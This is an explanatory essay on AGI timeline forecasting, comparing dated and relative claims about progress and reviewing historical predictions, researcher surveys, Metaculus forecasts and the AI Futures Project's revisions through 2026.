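# AGI timelines: are relative claims about progress more forecastable than dates?

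## What is an AGI timeline, and what is a relative claim about progress?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. An AGI timeline is a forecast of when it will arrive. Researchers, company executives and professional forecasters make these forecasts and have often revised them, to both earlier and later dates.

Some people prefer to describe progress toward AGI without naming a year. A TIME interview with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, published in August 2026, included both a dated forecast and a claim of this kind. Altman said that before the end of 2026 OpenAI would have a system that he would consider AGI. Mark Chen, who leads OpenAI's research, estimated that the company had already come about 80% of the way. Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026) pointed out that this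 figure rests on no scientific measurement. Altman's forecast can be checked within months, although by his own judgment of what counts as AGI, while Chen's estimate has no deadline.

Chen made a relative claim, meaning one about progress that names no calendar date. Other relative claims concern which milestone comes first, how much time separates two milestones, or how fast progress is relative to a stated reference. Can we be more confident in dated claims or relative ones, and why?

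### A timeline is a distribution over years

A full AGI timeline is a probability distribution. It assigns some chance to AGI arriving in 2027, some to 2028, and so on, with a remainder for the distant future. People usually report only part of it, such as the median or an 80% interval. The median forecast is the year by which a forecaster, or the middle respondent of a group, gives a 50% chance of arrival. An 80% interval runs from the year by which the forecaster gives a 10% chance to the year by which they give a 90% chance.

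Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, publishes his full probability distribution for when AI will be "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". The philosopher Toby Ord works through it in *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay from Forethought. The most likely single year is 2028, the median is 2030, and the 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050.

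Each of these summaries would leave a listener with a quite different belief. A headline that tied Kokotajlo's name to 2028 would mislead, because he gives AGI only a 27% chance of arriving by then. The median represents his view better, but as Ord notes, most people would take "four years" to mean something like three to five years, while Kokotajlo sees a 10% chance that AGI arrives within one year and a 10% chance that it takes more than 25. The interval conveys how uncertain he is, but people rarely quote it, perhaps because it is too wide for a headline.

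The median of a forecast can also move later just because AGI has not yet arrived. Ord splits Kokotajlo's forecast by American presidential terms, with 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later. If 2030 ends without AGI and Kokotajlo has learned nothing else, half of his original probability is ruled out, and his new median is the date by which the original distribution reached 75%. The first three terms add up to 76% by January 2037, so the new median falls in about 2036, some six years later than the old one. For the same reason, one year without AGI is weak evidence against a broad forecast.

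Forethought's essay attributes part of the disagreement between "short" and "long" timelines to people quoting only parts of a probability distribution. One person warns that AI could transform the world within a few years, and another replies that ten or twenty years is more likely. Both can be right about the same distribution, and both are right about Ord's, which has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from three years to a hundred. Ord is forecasting "transformative AI", which he loosely describes as AI that is powerful enough to take over the world if its aims went wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. Kokotajlo forecasts a different event, so the eight-year gap between their medians doesn't measure how much they disagree.

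### What the forecasters are dating

Definitions of AGI differ in which people they compare the machine with, and on which tasks. Benjamin Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* compares four prominent ones. Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton defines AGI as AI that is at least as good as humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Researchers at Google DeepMind compare AI with people who have the relevant skill. Their "competent AGI" matches the 50th percentile of these people across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and their "expert AGI" matches the 90th. Yoshua Bengio, another Turing Award winner, and his co-authors list ten cognitive capabilities and require human-level performance on all of them. OpenAI's definition is economic and requires highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Todd interprets this to mean that employers would rather hire the AI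 for almost any job.

The longest-running surveys of AI researchers use the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) instead of AGI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) defines HLMI as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The survey's designers also asked respondents to ignore tasks in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to think about feasibility, not adoption, according to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). The standard is demanding because "every task" includes plumbing and surgery as well as desk work, and because a machine that does the work at twice the price of a human doesn't qualify. It is lenient about adoption, since HLMI could be feasible for years before most employers use it.

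The same surveys ask separately about full automation of labor, the point at which machines could carry out every occupation. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the 2016 survey, in which 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences put full automation much later than HLMI, giving it an even chance of arriving within 122 years. Yet full automation should come no later than HLMI, because occupations are made up of tasks, and machines that can do every task can do every occupation. If forecasters imagine something further off when they read "every occupation" than when they read "every task", their forecasts depend partly on the wording of the question.

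Two people can expect the same AI progress in every year and still give very different dates for AGI, because one defines it as AI that can do most office work and the other as AI that can do everything. For the same reason, people who name the same year may expect very different futures.

In the spring of 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had already arrived. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that by his own personal definition the company was "70-80% there". *OpenAI says 70% to 80% we're to AGI* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Huang had in mind an AI agent that builds a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, and that he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. So Huang may not think current systems are any more capable than Brockman does. Buntz also cites Gary Marcus, a cognitive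 scientist whose disagreement with both men would remain even if all three agreed on a definition. He regards large language models, the technology behind these systems, as flawed imitators, and disputes that AGI is close.

Even a forecaster with a fixed definition may struggle to say afterwards when the event took place. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Climbers can see its shape clearly from the valley and sensibly plan for it, but at its edge they cannot agree on whether they have entered it. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, Brockman suggested that people looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of AGI to about that time, and perhaps to that model. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that outside evaluators disputed the claim. Readers might therefore disagree about whether a forecast of "AGI in 2026" came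 true, even if they were judging the same model.

### Four kinds of relative claim

Relative claims need definitions as much as dates do. They differ in what they assert about the path. Here, T(A) is the date on which milestone A arrives, and T(B) is the date on which milestone B arrives.

- A fraction claim puts a number on the share of the distance to AGI that AI developers have covered. "We are 80% of the way there" is a fraction claim. It presupposes a starting point, an end point and a scale that runs between them.
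- An order claim asserts that one milestone will come before another, or T(A) < T(B). For example: AI will take over the coding at a leading AI company before it takes over the research.
- A gap claim is about the length of time between two milestones, T(B) − T(A). For example: less than two years will pass between AI that does all the coding and AI that does all the research.
- A pace claim compares the speed of progress with a stated reference. For example: events are unfolding at half the speed of those in a published scenario such as *AI 2027*.

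Claims about the order of milestones, or the gap between them, usually concern milestones narrower than AGI. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has defined a series of milestones, which Todd sets out. An automated coder can do all the coding at a leading AI company, replacing its whole software engineering staff. A superhuman AI researcher can do all the company's AI research and development. A higher milestone is the one Kokotajlo's distribution covers, an AI that equals top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence is higher still, and the group defines it as AI that exceeds the best humans by twice the margin that separates them from the median professional. A claim about the order of these milestones, or the time between two of them, can be true whether they are all reached this decade or in the 2040s.

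People often mix these kinds of claims. Todd gives about a 25% chance that AI able to automate AI research arrives before 2029, and adds that this could lead to fully general AI soon after. The first part is a dated forecast, and the second is a loose gap claim, since "soon" could mean months or several years.

Relative claims can also be turned into dates by adding information. If the date of the first milestone is known, an order claim gives only the earliest possible date for the second, while a gap claim gives the second date itself. A fraction claim needs a speed. A company that took eight years to cover 80% of the distance has two years to go if its speed holds, and much less if it is accelerating. Chen's estimate and Altman's date, given in the same interview, can therefore both be right, but the 80% figure alone does not imply a date.

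### Time horizon, doubling time and effective compute

Claims about pace need something to measure. Three quantities do most of this work in arguments over timelines.

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person needs for the task. A model with a two-hour horizon at 50% completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may work for only a few minutes. To measure the horizon, evaluators time skilled people on a collection of tasks and record which of the same tasks the model completes. Models tend to fail more often on tasks that take people longer, and the horizon is the length at which the success rate falls to the stated level. The same model has a shorter horizon if evaluators require an 80% success rate.

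Doubling time is the time a measured quantity, here usually the time horizon, takes to double. If H is today's horizon and d is the doubling time, the horizon after time t is H × 2^(t/d), as long as the trend holds. If the best models have a horizon of one hour, reaching a working month, or about 167 hours, takes between seven and eight doublings. That is about 44 months if the doubling time is six months, and about 30 months if it is four. A two-month disagreement about the doubling time therefore leads to a disagreement of more than a year about the date.

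Effective compute is training computation, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Training computation alone understates progress because researchers keep finding methods that reach the same performance with fewer operations. If a developer uses ten times as much computation as before, and its new methods need a third as much for a given result, its effective compute has grown thirtyfold. Any figure for effective compute depends on which year's algorithms serve as the baseline.

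Effective compute measures the input to a model's development, while time horizon measures the resulting capability. Neither has an agreed value at which AGI begins, so a forecaster who extrapolates either one to a date must first choose a threshold. Two forecasters who agree on the trend can still choose different thresholds.

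## How accurate were predictions of human-level AI before deep learning?

Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, came to dominate AI research in the 2010s. Researchers had been predicting dates for human-level AI since 1950, and many of those dates have passed. This record gives some support to the common claims that AI researchers have always been too optimistic and that AGI is "always 20 years away". But the claims are more popular than the evidence warrants, partly because people usually repeat the best-known predictions without their context.

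### The famous early predictions

The British mathematician Alan Turing made one of the earliest predictions and stated it with unusual care (Turing, 1950). He proposed an "imitation game" in which an interrogator questions a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. He believed that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ would play it so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questioning. By 2000, ordinary computers had more storage than that, but no program could play the game that well, so the prediction failed. Even success would not have meant AGI, since the machine only had to fool three in ten interrogators for five minutes. Turing also expected that by the end of the century one could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted",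 which is too vague to score.

*Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), which Herbert Simon delivered as a speech in November 1957, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new mathematical theorem and write music that critics valued. It also predicted that by then most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs "or of qualitative statements", an alternative that made this prediction hard to prove wrong. The chess prediction came true in 1997, 30 years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov (Conversable Economist, *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*, 2020). Simon's most sweeping claim, that machines would handle the whole range of problems that human minds do, had no deadline more specific than "a visible future".

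Luke Muehlhauser checked many of these predictions against their original texts for the funder Open Philanthropy, and found that some of the optimism rested on a relative claim. His *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016) quotes a history of the field according to which early researchers believed the principles behind great chess would prove to be the principles behind all intelligence. If so, general AI should have followed soon after a chess champion. But Deep Blue could only play chess, so the researchers had misjudged the gap between the two milestones as well as the date of the first.

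Simon's other famous prediction is that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers often date it to 1965, but Muehlhauser traces it to 1960 and doubts that Simon had human-level AI in mind, because Simon expects in the same passage that people will keep a comparative advantage in many jobs. However, people can have a comparative advantage in some jobs even if machines are better at all of them, and in 1980 machines plainly couldn't do all the work that people could.

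I. J. Good, a British mathematician and cryptologist, revised his forecast several times. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5. In 1962 he predicted that machines would take over the hardest problems in science in 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine far beyond any human intellect in about 1994, give or take ten years. His predicted date had moved 16 years later since 1962, and his latest range ended in 2004 without such a machine.

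Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, said in 1961 that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within his lifetime. This hadn't happened when he died in 2016, but because he said only "may", the prediction wasn't wrong. In 1967 he made a stronger prediction, that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". He didn't define a generation, but on any ordinary reading this prediction had failed by the end of the 1990s.

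Minsky probably did not make the most extreme prediction attributed to him. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach reported in *Life* magazine that Minsky expected "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and later called the quotation "made up". Muehlhauser gives good reasons to distrust the article, which misspelled the name of the robot it was about, called Turing "Ronald" and claimed that a machine that could barely get down a straight corridor could explore the moon. Minsky's actual expectations in 1970 are unclear. He later recalled sharing his colleague John McCarthy's almost unfalsifiable view that an intelligent system would take between four and four hundred years.

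Later forecasters based their predictions on hardware. The roboticist Hans Moravec extrapolated the growth of computing power to the point where it would match his estimate of the human brain's. The inventor Ray Kurzweil also relied on the growth of computing, and predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test, as the imitation game is now known, by 2029. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) object in *How We're Predicting AI* that arguments from hardware work only if AI needs no new insights, and that forecasters often fail to show this. Turing's forecast illustrates the problem, since computers had the storage he predicted on time but still lacked a program that could play the game as well as he expected. Kurzweil's deadline has not yet passed, and whether his prediction is judged correct may depend on how hard the judges make the test.

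### What a wider group expected in 1972

These predictions came from people who volunteered them. In the earliest known survey, published in 1973, the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence how long it would take to build a computing system with adult human intelligence. According to *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, nobody answered five years, one answered 10, 16 answered 20, 20 answered 50, and 26 answered more than 50. The median answer was 50 years, or 2022.

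Only 17 of those 63 answers were for 20 years or less, so Simon and Minsky's predictions were not typical of the field, at least by 1972. *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), by AI Impacts, a research group that collects AI forecasts, notes that Michie's respondents thought human-level AI was more years away than respondents in recent surveys do. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, observed that almost three quarters of the 1972 forecasts had not yet proved wrong. The 50-year answers pointed to 2022, and few people would say that a machine had adult human intelligence by then. But if Brockman's disputed suggestion is right and AGI dates from about September 2026, the median answer was only four years too early.

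According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, it is unclear whether Michie ran the poll, and nobody seems to have asked the respondents how confident they were. The poll also came at the end of what Muehlhauser identifies as the peak of AI hype, from 1956 to 1973, so the same people might have given shorter timelines in 1960. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports slightly different numbers for the poll as percentages, but they add up to 62 and are almost certainly counts of people.

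### Is AGI always 20 years away?

The main evidence for this saying comes from Armstrong and Sotala's study. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had searched the literature and collected 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a timeline. Stuart Armstrong reduced each timeline to a single year. He used the year to which a predictor gave 50% probability, the midpoint of a range, or the median expert's answer where a prediction summarized a group. Some wording required judgment, since "within thirty years" can mean a range or an end date. The choice matters a good deal, because "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" could end up 50 years apart.

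The predicted dates varied widely, and experts often differed by fifty years. There was still a cluster at 16 to 25 years ahead, which included 21 of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert and 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert. A cynical explanation is that 20 years is close enough to make a researcher's work seem important but too far away for anyone to prove the researcher wrong before retirement. About two thirds of the expert predictions fell outside the cluster, so experts did not always place AI about 20 years away.

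Armstrong and Sotala also tested the "Maes-Garreau law", which holds that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a later re-analysis, found almost no correlation (−0.017) between people's ages and how far off they thought AI was. If the law held, older people should have given much shorter forecasts.

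Their more damning result was that experts and non-experts gave nearly identical forecasts, and that both resembled 15 predictions that had already failed. The resemblance to failed predictions is weaker evidence than it looks, because a collection of failures will contain mostly short-range forecasts whether or not forecasters are biased. For example, a prediction made in 1970 could have failed by 2012 only if its date was less than 42 years ahead.

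The comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column for expertise, but did have one for how each predictor had reached a date. In that column, 62 predictions were labeled "expert authority", exactly the supposed number of experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had misread the column. As a result, an AI researcher who argued from a model could count as a non-expert, while Darrach, the *Life* journalist, counted as an expert. Kurzweil, Good and Moravec each appeared in both groups.

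The tendency to predict AI in about 20 years was much stronger among people working specifically on AGI than among other AI researchers. When Armstrong regrouped the predictors by occupation, using a slightly wider window of 10 to 25 years, 54% of the AGI group gave dates in that window, compared with 27% of the other researchers. Another 23% of the other researchers put AI more than 75 years away.

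AI Impacts also cleaned the data, removing duplicates, survey results entered as single predictions, and repeat predictions by the same person within ten years. After it added some others, the dataset had 65 predictions, with a median of about 30 years until human-level AI. The six made before 1980 were all shorter than that, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time. This supports the view that the earliest published forecasts were unusually optimistic.

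Otherwise, the number of years people predicted until AI hardly depended on when they made their predictions (the correlation was 0.13). The saying is therefore partly right, since predictors did not on the whole say that AI was getting closer as the years passed. But most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, and Muehlhauser notes that the original search found only three individual forecasts made between 1971 and 1992, two of them Moravec's. With so few forecasts from those two decades, the data can't show what people "always" said.

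### The last large survey before the change

Survey answers in the 2000s varied with the audience. At a 2006 Dartmouth College conference marking fifty years since the meeting that founded the field of AI, 41% of respondents said it would take more than 50 years for machines to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said it would never happen. Among 21 people surveyed at a 2009 conference on AGI, the median estimate for when a machine could pass the Turing test was 2040.

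Müller and Bostrom tried to reach a broader sample in 2012 and 2013. They asked respondents by what year they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), assuming no major disruption to science. They defined this as a machine that can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human", a much lower bar than "every task", which later HLMI surveys used.

| Group | Replies | Response rate | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
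|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI conference | 43 | 49% | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI conferences | 72 | 65% | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 | 10% | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 | 31% | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The survey's best-known result, a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040, is the AGI group's median. The other three groups' medians were 2048 or 2050. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) point out in *Forecasting Transformative AI* that the AGI group supplied over 40% of the replies. Its members had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom helped to organize. The averages also leave out people who answered "never", as 16.5% of respondents did when asked for the year by which the chance would reach 90%.

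The groups also disagreed when asked about an interval rather than a calendar date. The AGI group's median estimate was a 90% chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of high-level machine intelligence. The most-cited authors' median estimate was 50%.

### How much this record proves about dates

Optimistic predictions are quoted more often than skeptical ones. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", but his remark is much less famous than Simon's. Muehlhauser found that most early papers on AI gave no forecast. Skeptics may have had less reason to publish one. AI Impacts estimates that people surveyed give dates about a decade later than similar people do in public statements, although only about half of its comparisons showed a clear difference.

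The collected predictions are also a narrow sample. According to *Forecasting AI Progress*, AI Impacts knew of around 1,300 public predictions by 2018, about twenty times the number in its cleaned dataset. By Muehlhauser's count, about 70% of that dataset came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

Research on expert judgment gives a better reason to distrust dates, one that doesn't depend on the dataset. Armstrong and Sotala cite findings that experts do well when they repeat similar tasks, get quick feedback and can break a problem into parts. Someone forecasting when AGI will arrive gets no feedback for decades and faces an event that happens once. Breaking the problem into parts is the only one of these conditions that a forecaster can do much about.

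That argument supports wide intervals, but not shifting forecasts in a particular direction. The failures of Simon, Good and Minsky show that eminent researchers can be wrong by decades when they name a date, but not that a later forecaster who names a near date is wrong. They also tell us little about long forecasts, most of which can't be scored yet. The overall median in the 2012–13 survey, for example, was 2040.

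## How have forecasts moved since 2016, and why?

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, with nearly the same questions each time. The median date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 19 years earlier over those surveys. Some individual forecasters moved much further. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose record is unusually complete, moved his dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. New evidence about AI explains part of this movement. Some of the rest comes from changes in who answered, how the question was asked, and which milestone people had in mind.

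### Four surveys of AI researchers

The 2016 survey in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* went to everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 21% of the 1,634 researchers contacted replied. Its median forecast for high-level machine intelligence was 2061, compared with 2040 in Müller and Bostrom's survey. Its stricter definition of the term may explain much of the difference.

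Each respondent gave three points on a curve of probability against time. The analysts fitted a smooth curve to each person's points, averaged the curves, and reported the year in which the average reached 50%. That year is not the same as the middle respondent's answer. If one person gives HLMI a 90% chance by 2040 and another gives it 10%, the average is 50% in 2040, even though neither of them thinks the chance is 50%.

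The 2022 and 2023 figures below come from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), except the 2022 sample size, which comes from the peer-reviewed version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026. The Hungarian business site Portfolio reported the results in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

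| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labor | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The forecast date for HLMI hardly moved between 2016 and 2022. *Forecasting AI Progress* describes a 2019 survey that included 49 of the 2016 respondents. The survey's full sample put human-level machine intelligence at 2060, using a definition that was slightly easier to meet. The HLMI date moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, and another five years earlier by the end of 2024.

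OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which is the obvious explanation for the jump, but the sample also changed. In 2023 AI Impacts recruited from six publication venues, more than the year before, offered each participant $50, and received almost four times as many responses. This could matter because forecasts in the 2016 survey varied widely with where respondents had been undergraduates. Those who had studied in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, and those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. A sample with more of the first group would give an earlier date even if nobody had changed their mind. Citation counts and seniority did not predict people's answers in 2016.

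AI Impacts found that most groups it invited in 2023 replied at similar rates. That is reassuring about the 2023 survey, but it doesn't make the pool of invited researchers the same as in 2022. Surveying the same people repeatedly would show how much of the shift came from researchers changing their minds and how much from a change in the sample. Zhang and colleagues did re-survey 49 researchers, but that is too few to settle much, and they answered in 2019, before the 13-year jump. Still, a change in the sample would have to be very large to produce that jump by itself, and forecasts for most of the narrower tasks in the survey also moved earlier. Researchers probably changed their minds, though perhaps by somewhat less than 13 years.

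Between 2016 and 2023, the date by which the aggregate forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance moved 14 years earlier, but the 10% date moved two years later, from 2025 to 2027. Researchers in 2023 put the 10% date only four years away, compared with nine in 2016. The date still moved later because seven years had passed without HLMI.

Only about 10% of the people invited to take the December 2024 survey replied. According to Portfolio, the survey's designers think it probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts recruits. The answers were about 21 months old when they appeared, so although 2042 is the best available figure for what published researchers thought at the end of 2024, it is a poor guide to what they think now.

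### How much the wording matters

The surveys include two experiments on wording, in which respondents randomly received different versions of the questions. In the first, some respondents named the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, while others gave the probability that it would exist after a fixed number of years. A consistent forecaster's answers would fit the same probability curve in either version.

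In the 2016 survey, people's forecasts depended on how the question was asked. In a regression on the data, people who had to name years gave a median about 30% nearer than people who had to give probabilities. Someone whose probabilities implied 40 years would, on this estimate, have said about 28 if asked for a year. The effect for HLMI only just reached statistical significance, but a similar discrepancy appeared in every forecasting question in the survey. Perhaps being asked for a year suggests to people that the event will happen. Since nobody knew which version produced better forecasts, the analysts averaged the two. Müller and Bostrom had asked only for years, which is another reason not to compare their 2040 directly with the 2016 survey's 2061.

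The second experiment compared HLMI with full automation of labor, and the effect was far larger. In 2023 the two dates were 69 years apart, more than five times the change in the HLMI date that made headlines that year. As the first section explained, the date for full automation should not be later at all. Respondents were randomly assigned only one of the two questions, so no individual contradicted himself, and the gap must come from the wording rather than from a difference between the groups. The gap was 56 years in the latest survey, whose designers say they do not know why it is so large.

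*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organization RAND, gives a mistaken explanation, that full automation of labor requires economic deployment as well as capability. The survey question is only about whether machines "could be built" to do each job better and more cheaply. Language models wrote most of the review's first draft, which researchers then checked and revised. Its survey medians match the originals, and its estimate that framing can shift a date by ten to fifteen years is about what the 2016 regression implies.

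Forecasts for HLMI and full automation give very different dates, but they have recently changed by similar proportions. Between 2022 and 2023, the expected wait for HLMI fell 37%, from 38 years to 24, and the expected wait for full automation fell 35%, from 142 years to 93. By December 2024, the wait for HLMI had fallen by another quarter and the wait for full automation by another fifth. Respondents who gave dates decades apart seem to have roughly agreed on the proportion by which the wait had shrunk. Between 2016 and 2022, however, the wait for HLMI shrank while the wait for full automation grew by 20 years.

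AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends pooling the questions about tasks and occupations and quoting a range instead of a median year. The pooled forecast gives a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations becomes feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The 13-year change in one of the medians looks small next to that 55-year range.

### Metaculus and the expert panel

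Metaculus, a website where volunteers are scored on the accuracy of their forecasts, has run questions on AGI for years, and its median dates moved much closer after 2020. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts of this kind, including ones that require skill with robots, fell from about 50 years away to about five years away as of 2025, or roughly 2030. In July 2026, Metaculus's own list of AGI questions gave August 2028 for a "weakly general" system and October 2032 for the first general AI system, a harder milestone. If both accounts are right, the date for the harder milestone has moved a couple of years later since its nearest point. The site's forecasters change over time, so, as with the surveys, shifts in these medians may partly reflect who is answering.

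The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI experts alongside superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. For the survey, AGI means a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. In the spring of 2026, the median expert saw an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median dates of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters, assuming most panelists do come to agree by then. Without that assumption, the medians would be later.

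The panel gave a later date than the December 2024 survey did. This is surprising because the panel answered more than a year later, and its milestone leaves out physical work and so should be easier than HLMI. But the two results don't reveal a trend, because the panelists are different people from the survey's respondents and their question has a different form. A question about what a panel will agree on is also easy to misread. The institute had to reword an earlier report that had presented the answer to such a question as an ordinary probability.

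The same panel expects rapid progress on a narrower measure. The median expert gave even odds that by 2030 an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. Superforecasters said 2028, and members of the public said 2037. When the survey opened, the best model managed tasks that take about an hour and a half. So the experts thought such systems might be only four years away, and that AGI would take another two decades after that.

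### Two forecasters with a long record

Individual forecasters can at least explain why they changed their minds. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the past median forecasts for AGI of Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland. AGI means AI that matches top human experts, as it did for the distribution in the first section.

| When stated | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
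|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | |
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | |
| November 2020 | 2030 | |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
| December 2024–January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

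The early entries are rough. Lifland inferred Kokotajlo's 2018 median from the 30% chance Kokotajlo had given to human-level AI by 2040. The November 2020 figure was for a "point of no return", which could come before or after AGI, so part of the apparent 20-year shift that year may reflect a change in what he was forecasting. Kokotajlo's next large change came after he joined OpenAI in 2022, and he then kept the same median for more than two years.

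Lifland gives more varied reasons, including some weak ones. In 2021 his median was 2060, partly because he assumed that people who go into AI safety are disposed to believe in short timelines. In July 2022 he moved to 2050 after finding that he had badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU, tests of mathematics and academic knowledge. By January 2024 he had moved to 2038. He no longer remembers exactly why, but suspects that GPT-4 was part of the reason. He then moved to 2035, at least partly because he was spending time around people with shorter timelines. Later that year he moved to 2032 after seeing early results from a forecasting model he was helping to build, and higher scores than he had expected on a test of AI research engineering.

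In 2025 both men changed direction and moved their forecasts later. Kokotajlo did so in February, persuaded by an argument from Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic about how much work would remain after AI had mastered the existing benchmarks. He added that slowing gains from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, had probably shaped his intuitions. Lifland followed in July because of corrections to the forecasting model and evidence that AI tools had slowed some programmers down. In December the group released a new model that put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one had. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) attributes much of this difference to lower expectations of how far AI would speed up AI research before coding was fully automated.

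### How the press reported the change

Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved by about two and a half years, and Lifland's by about three and a half. Newspapers reported these revisions as a retreat from a prediction of AGI in 2027, which overstated both the original claim and the change. When *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025, 2027 was Kokotajlo's most likely single year, but his median was already 2028. The scenario kept its date partly because "it would be annoying to change", according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, whose author worked on the project and suggested treating the scenario as a fast one, at about the 80th percentile. Several newspapers compared Kokotajlo's old most likely year with the new model's median. They also attributed the new median to Kokotajlo, although the website's default results used Lifland's assumptions.

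Other reports mixed up the milestones. Isshiki's Japanese article *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* ("AGI in 2031, ASI in 2034?") used the new model's dates, which were May 2031 for an automated coder and July 2034 for artificial superintelligence. The first date is not for AGI, because a company could have an automated coder without having AI that matches top experts in law or medicine. The article also attributed the delay to shortages of electricity, data centers and chips, whereas the AI Futures Project stressed lower expectations of how much AI would help with research.

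### Why the dates came forward again in 2026

The forecasts reversed direction within months. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives four reasons. Two concern better data on time horizons from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A third is that Kokotajlo now thought, based on those data, that the time horizon was doubling every four months instead of every five and a half.

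The fourth reason is that Kokotajlo lowered his requirement for an automated coder. He had assumed it would need to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a skilled person three years, but he cut this to one year because he was impressed by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings of task length, so at four months per doubling the cut removes about six months from a simple extrapolation. A good part of the revision therefore came from the lower requirement rather than from any change in the measured speed of progress.

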